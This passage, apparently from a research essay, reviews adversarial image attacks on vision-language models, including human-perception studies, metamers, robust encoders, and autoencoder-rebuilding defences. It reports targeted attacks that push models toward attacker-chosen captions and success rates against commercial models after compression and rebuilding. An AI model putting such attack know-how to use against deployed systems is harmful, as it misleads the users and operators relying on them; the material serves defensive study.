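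Neither study had participants say what the photographs showed. Zhao and colleagues report that the pixel changes in successful attacks tend to contain clearer shapes from the target. This is an impression from selected examples, but it makes it plausible that people could notice something of the target too.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested this with attacks on image classifiers. In three experiments with a total of 1,174 participants, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. They could look for as long as they wanted, and the budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255. In each experiment, the classifiers favoured one version:

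| Photograph | The two versions | Bias towards the version the classifiers favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Shows the class in question | Altered to look more like the class, or less | 3–5 points |
| Shows something else | Altered towards the class, or with the same changes mirrored left to right | 5–7 points |
| Shows something else | Altered towards the class, or towards a third class | 5–7 points |

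The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The team probably measured the bias from 50%, in which case a bias of 6 points means people chose the predicted version about 56% of the time. The bias grew with the budget and appeared for every class tested, such as "cat" against "truck".

The mirrored version is a good control because its pixel changes are just as large but no longer line up with the photograph. The third experiment also alternated the question between the two target classes, which rules out that people just chose the less damaged picture. So some of what an attack adds influences people in the intended direction.

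But participants could make this choice without seeing a cat. They had to pick one of the two versions even if neither looked anything like a cat, so someone could see the same omelette in both and pick the one that seemed very slightly more cat-like. In the toy example, the attack would have raised c from 0.10 to perhaps 0.11, while the encoder's score jumped to 0.9.

Veerabadran and colleagues also showed 38 people each photograph briefly and asked them to choose between its true class and the target. The budget was 32/255, twice the usual size. People made errors 4 to 9 percentage points more often with the altered photographs than when the same pixel changes were applied upside down. This is weaker evidence about the target, because large changes may have hidden features people needed to recognize the original. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which is one reason they ran the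 other experiments.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether people can tell what label a network will give an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* argues that they often can, though it includes images with obvious changes, some of which affected up to 14% of the pixels. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and networks to educated guesses from features such as colour, made easier by the limited choice of answers. When its experiments controlled for the choice of images, the available answers and similar factors, agreement fell to near chance. Both papers mostly concern stranger images than the lightly altered photographs used in attacks on vision-language models, but the second gives good reason to distrust any test in which people only choose between a few labels.

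### Metamers

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. For example, a pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light look identical to people, although an instrument can tell them apart. *MAME* uses this definition and searches for metamers with the help of human feedback.

If an attack matched the embedding of its picture anchor exactly, the altered dog photograph and the target picture of a cat would be metamers for the surrogate encoder, though obviously not for people. Metamers are different inputs that produce the same response in a system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use metamers of this kind in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* to compare networks with biological perception. They conclude that the two have different invariances, which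 are changes to the input that leave a system's response the same.

An image has far more pixel values than its pooled embedding has coordinates, so an encoder must map a great many different images, called metamers, to almost any given embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of cat pictures together but does much less to keep other images away from them, because most possible images never occur in the training data. An attacker needs only one of these unwanted neighbours within the perturbation budget of each photograph.

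The victim model's metamers may differ from the surrogate's, so two images can be equivalent for the surrogate and different for the victim. The weaker argument has the same problem, because two images can also be equivalent for the surrogate and different for people.

### Encoders trained on altered images

One way to keep an image's embedding from moving when its visible content stays the same is adversarial training. A program alters the training images to make the encoder fail, then adjusts the encoder so that it gets them right. Malik and colleagues compared several encoders trained this way inside LLaVA.

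FARE starts from CLIP and learns to keep the embeddings of altered images close to CLIP's original ones, so that the encoder can replace CLIP in an existing model. AdvXLCLIP-L instead went through adversarial training from the start, on a huge collection of images and text from the web, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to work with it. They also tried adding altered images to LLaVA's own training. These are the results under a strong untargeted attack, with full access to the model and a budget of 8/255. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people:

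| Image encoder | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attacked | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA also trained on altered images | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

LLaVA's scores on unaltered images fell modestly with AdvXLCLIP-L, by about 4 points on captions and 3 on questions. FARE lowered the caption score several times as much. Scores on questions about text in images fell more than average, from 42.9% to 39.0% with AdvXLCLIP-L and to 31.0% with FARE. In a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, the score fell from 86.4 with CLIP to 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L and 77.1 with FARE.

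The encoder has to be robust before LLaVA is trained on altered images. When Malik and colleagues trained the version with ordinary CLIP on such images, its caption score dropped to 54.8 on unaltered photographs and to zero under the strong attack. The language model apparently couldn't learn to undo what the attack did to CLIP's output.

Robust training narrows the gap with human judgement but doesn't close it. People would describe a photograph in the same way before and after most of these attacks, but the most robust version in the table still lost more than half of its caption score. The average cosine between its visual features for clean and altered images was about 0.95, compared with 0.53 for CLIP. As in the dog and cat example, where the cosine was 0.97, a small change in the features can still matter if it is in the right direction.

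The targeted tests are closer to the "cat" anchor, although Malik and colleagues optimized for a complete caption rather than an embedding. LLaVA with CLIP produced the chosen caption nearly every time. FARE gave some protection at a perturbation budget of 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255. The AdvXLCLIP-L versions suppressed the attack at both budgets while still describing the images well. The tests used only 25 photographs with three target captions each, too few to give precise rates.

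Robustness also doesn't guarantee agreement with people about which images are similar. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would be perfectly robust but useless. AdvXLCLIP-L's good scores on unaltered images rule out anything like that, but they measure the quality of answers, not whether distances between embeddings match people's judgements of similarity. Malik and colleagues didn't collect such judgements. A robust encoder might match them better, or its embeddings might only be harder for an attack to change.

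### Regenerating the image

A defender can also change the image instead of the encoder. Akbarian and colleagues pass the image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a smaller code and rebuilds it with some randomness each time. This mostly removes the faint adversarial patterns. Their consensus defence rebuilds the image ten times, runs the rest of the system on each version and takes the most common answer.

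On the ImageBind attack, rebuilding lowered the altered images' average cosine with the target from 0.72 to 0.12. It raised the cosine with the clean image's embedding from 0.11 to 0.82. (The paper's introduction describes these last two figures as similarities with the correct text label, but unaltered images score exactly 1 on the same measure, so the comparison must be with the clean image.) The table shows how often the classifier recognized the pictures that the generator made from the embeddings:

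| Defence | Clean image: original label | Altered image: original label | Altered image: target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Random shift, rotation or scaling | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| One rebuilt version | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Consensus of ten rebuilt versions | 46% | 43% | 0% |

The consensus defence removed the target and restored the original at about the rates the system achieves without an attack, and it barely reduced performance on clean images. The benefit seems to come more from the vote than from the autoencoder, since a single rebuilt version did worse than a single random shift, rotation or scaling. Akbarian and colleagues didn't test a vote over ten randomly transformed images, which would be the natural comparison.

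The defence may also be slower than reported. The team says the autoencoder takes 0.3 seconds and the rest of the system takes 18.3 seconds, an overhead of less than 2%. But the vote needs an answer for each of the ten versions, so the rest of the system has to run ten times.

An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can include it in the optimization. When Akbarian and colleagues tried this, most images stayed below a cosine similarity of 0.19 with the target after 3,000 rounds, and none reached the 0.8 required for success. That threshold is strict, since attacks without the defence typically changed the classifier's answer at around 0.52, but 0.19 is well below both. However, this was only one attempt by the defence's own designers, who note that MagNet, an earlier defence that also rebuilt images with autoencoders, proved vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

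These altered images were also unusually fragile. Even mirroring them left to right reduced the target's share from 62% to 0%. M-Attack-V2's images are much more robust. After JPEG compression, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time against GPT-4o, 68% against Claude 3.7 and 82% against Gemini 2.5. Zhao and colleagues then rebuilt the images with a diffusion model. Light rebuilding lowered the rates to 72%, 20% and 56%, and heavy rebuilding lowered them to between 6% and 8%. They don't report how well the models described unaltered images after the same rebuilding. Heavy rebuilding comes close to drawing a new picture, so it could easily change details that users care about.

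When a defence of this kind works, it supports the diagnosis that the closeness to "cat" depended on faint patterns that a person wouldn't need to recognize the picture, since a real photograph of a cat still shows a cat after it is rebuilt.

### A direct test

To test properly whether closeness in embedding space indicates closeness in meaning, researchers would have to vary the embedding distance and ask people to judge both the images and the models' answers. Existing studies cover parts of this. Participants in Zhao and colleagues' study judged whether photographs looked altered, and participants in Veerabadran and colleagues' study judged which of two versions of an image was more like a given class. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, three people compared the victim models' answers with the target meaning.

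An experiment combining these parts could start with a few hundred pairs of original and target pictures. For each pair, the researchers would make several altered images with different cosine similarities to the target. They would add ordinary pictures covering the same range of similarities, and versions of the altered images with the pixel changes mirrored. One group would describe each picture in their own words, then rate how similar it was in meaning to the original and to the target. A second group, who hadn't seen the altered images, would rate the victim model's answers against the same two pictures. The question of whether a picture looked altered should come last, so that people wouldn't be looking for flaws during the earlier tasks.

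Any effect on what people see is probably small, so a study needs many judgements to detect it. When people choose between two options, about 540 independent judgements are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 56%. Zhao and colleagues collected 100 judgements per attack when they compared four attacks, which was enough for their question but too few to detect a shift of this size reliably.

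The researchers could then plot the ratings against the cosine. If closeness meant the same thing for altered and ordinary images, the ratings of both would rise together as the cosine increased. From the evidence so far, I expect the ratings of altered images to rise slightly at most, and the ratings of the victim models' answers to rise steeply for some models and hardly at all for others.

Repeating the experiment with a robust encoder would be more informative because the outcome is harder to predict. Few altered images would get close to the target within the usual perturbation limit, so the researchers would have to allow larger changes. If the images that did get close began to look like cats, robust training would have brought the encoder's representation of a cat closer to people's concept of one. If they still looked like dogs with a strange texture, robust training would only have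 increased the size of the change needed to fool the encoder.
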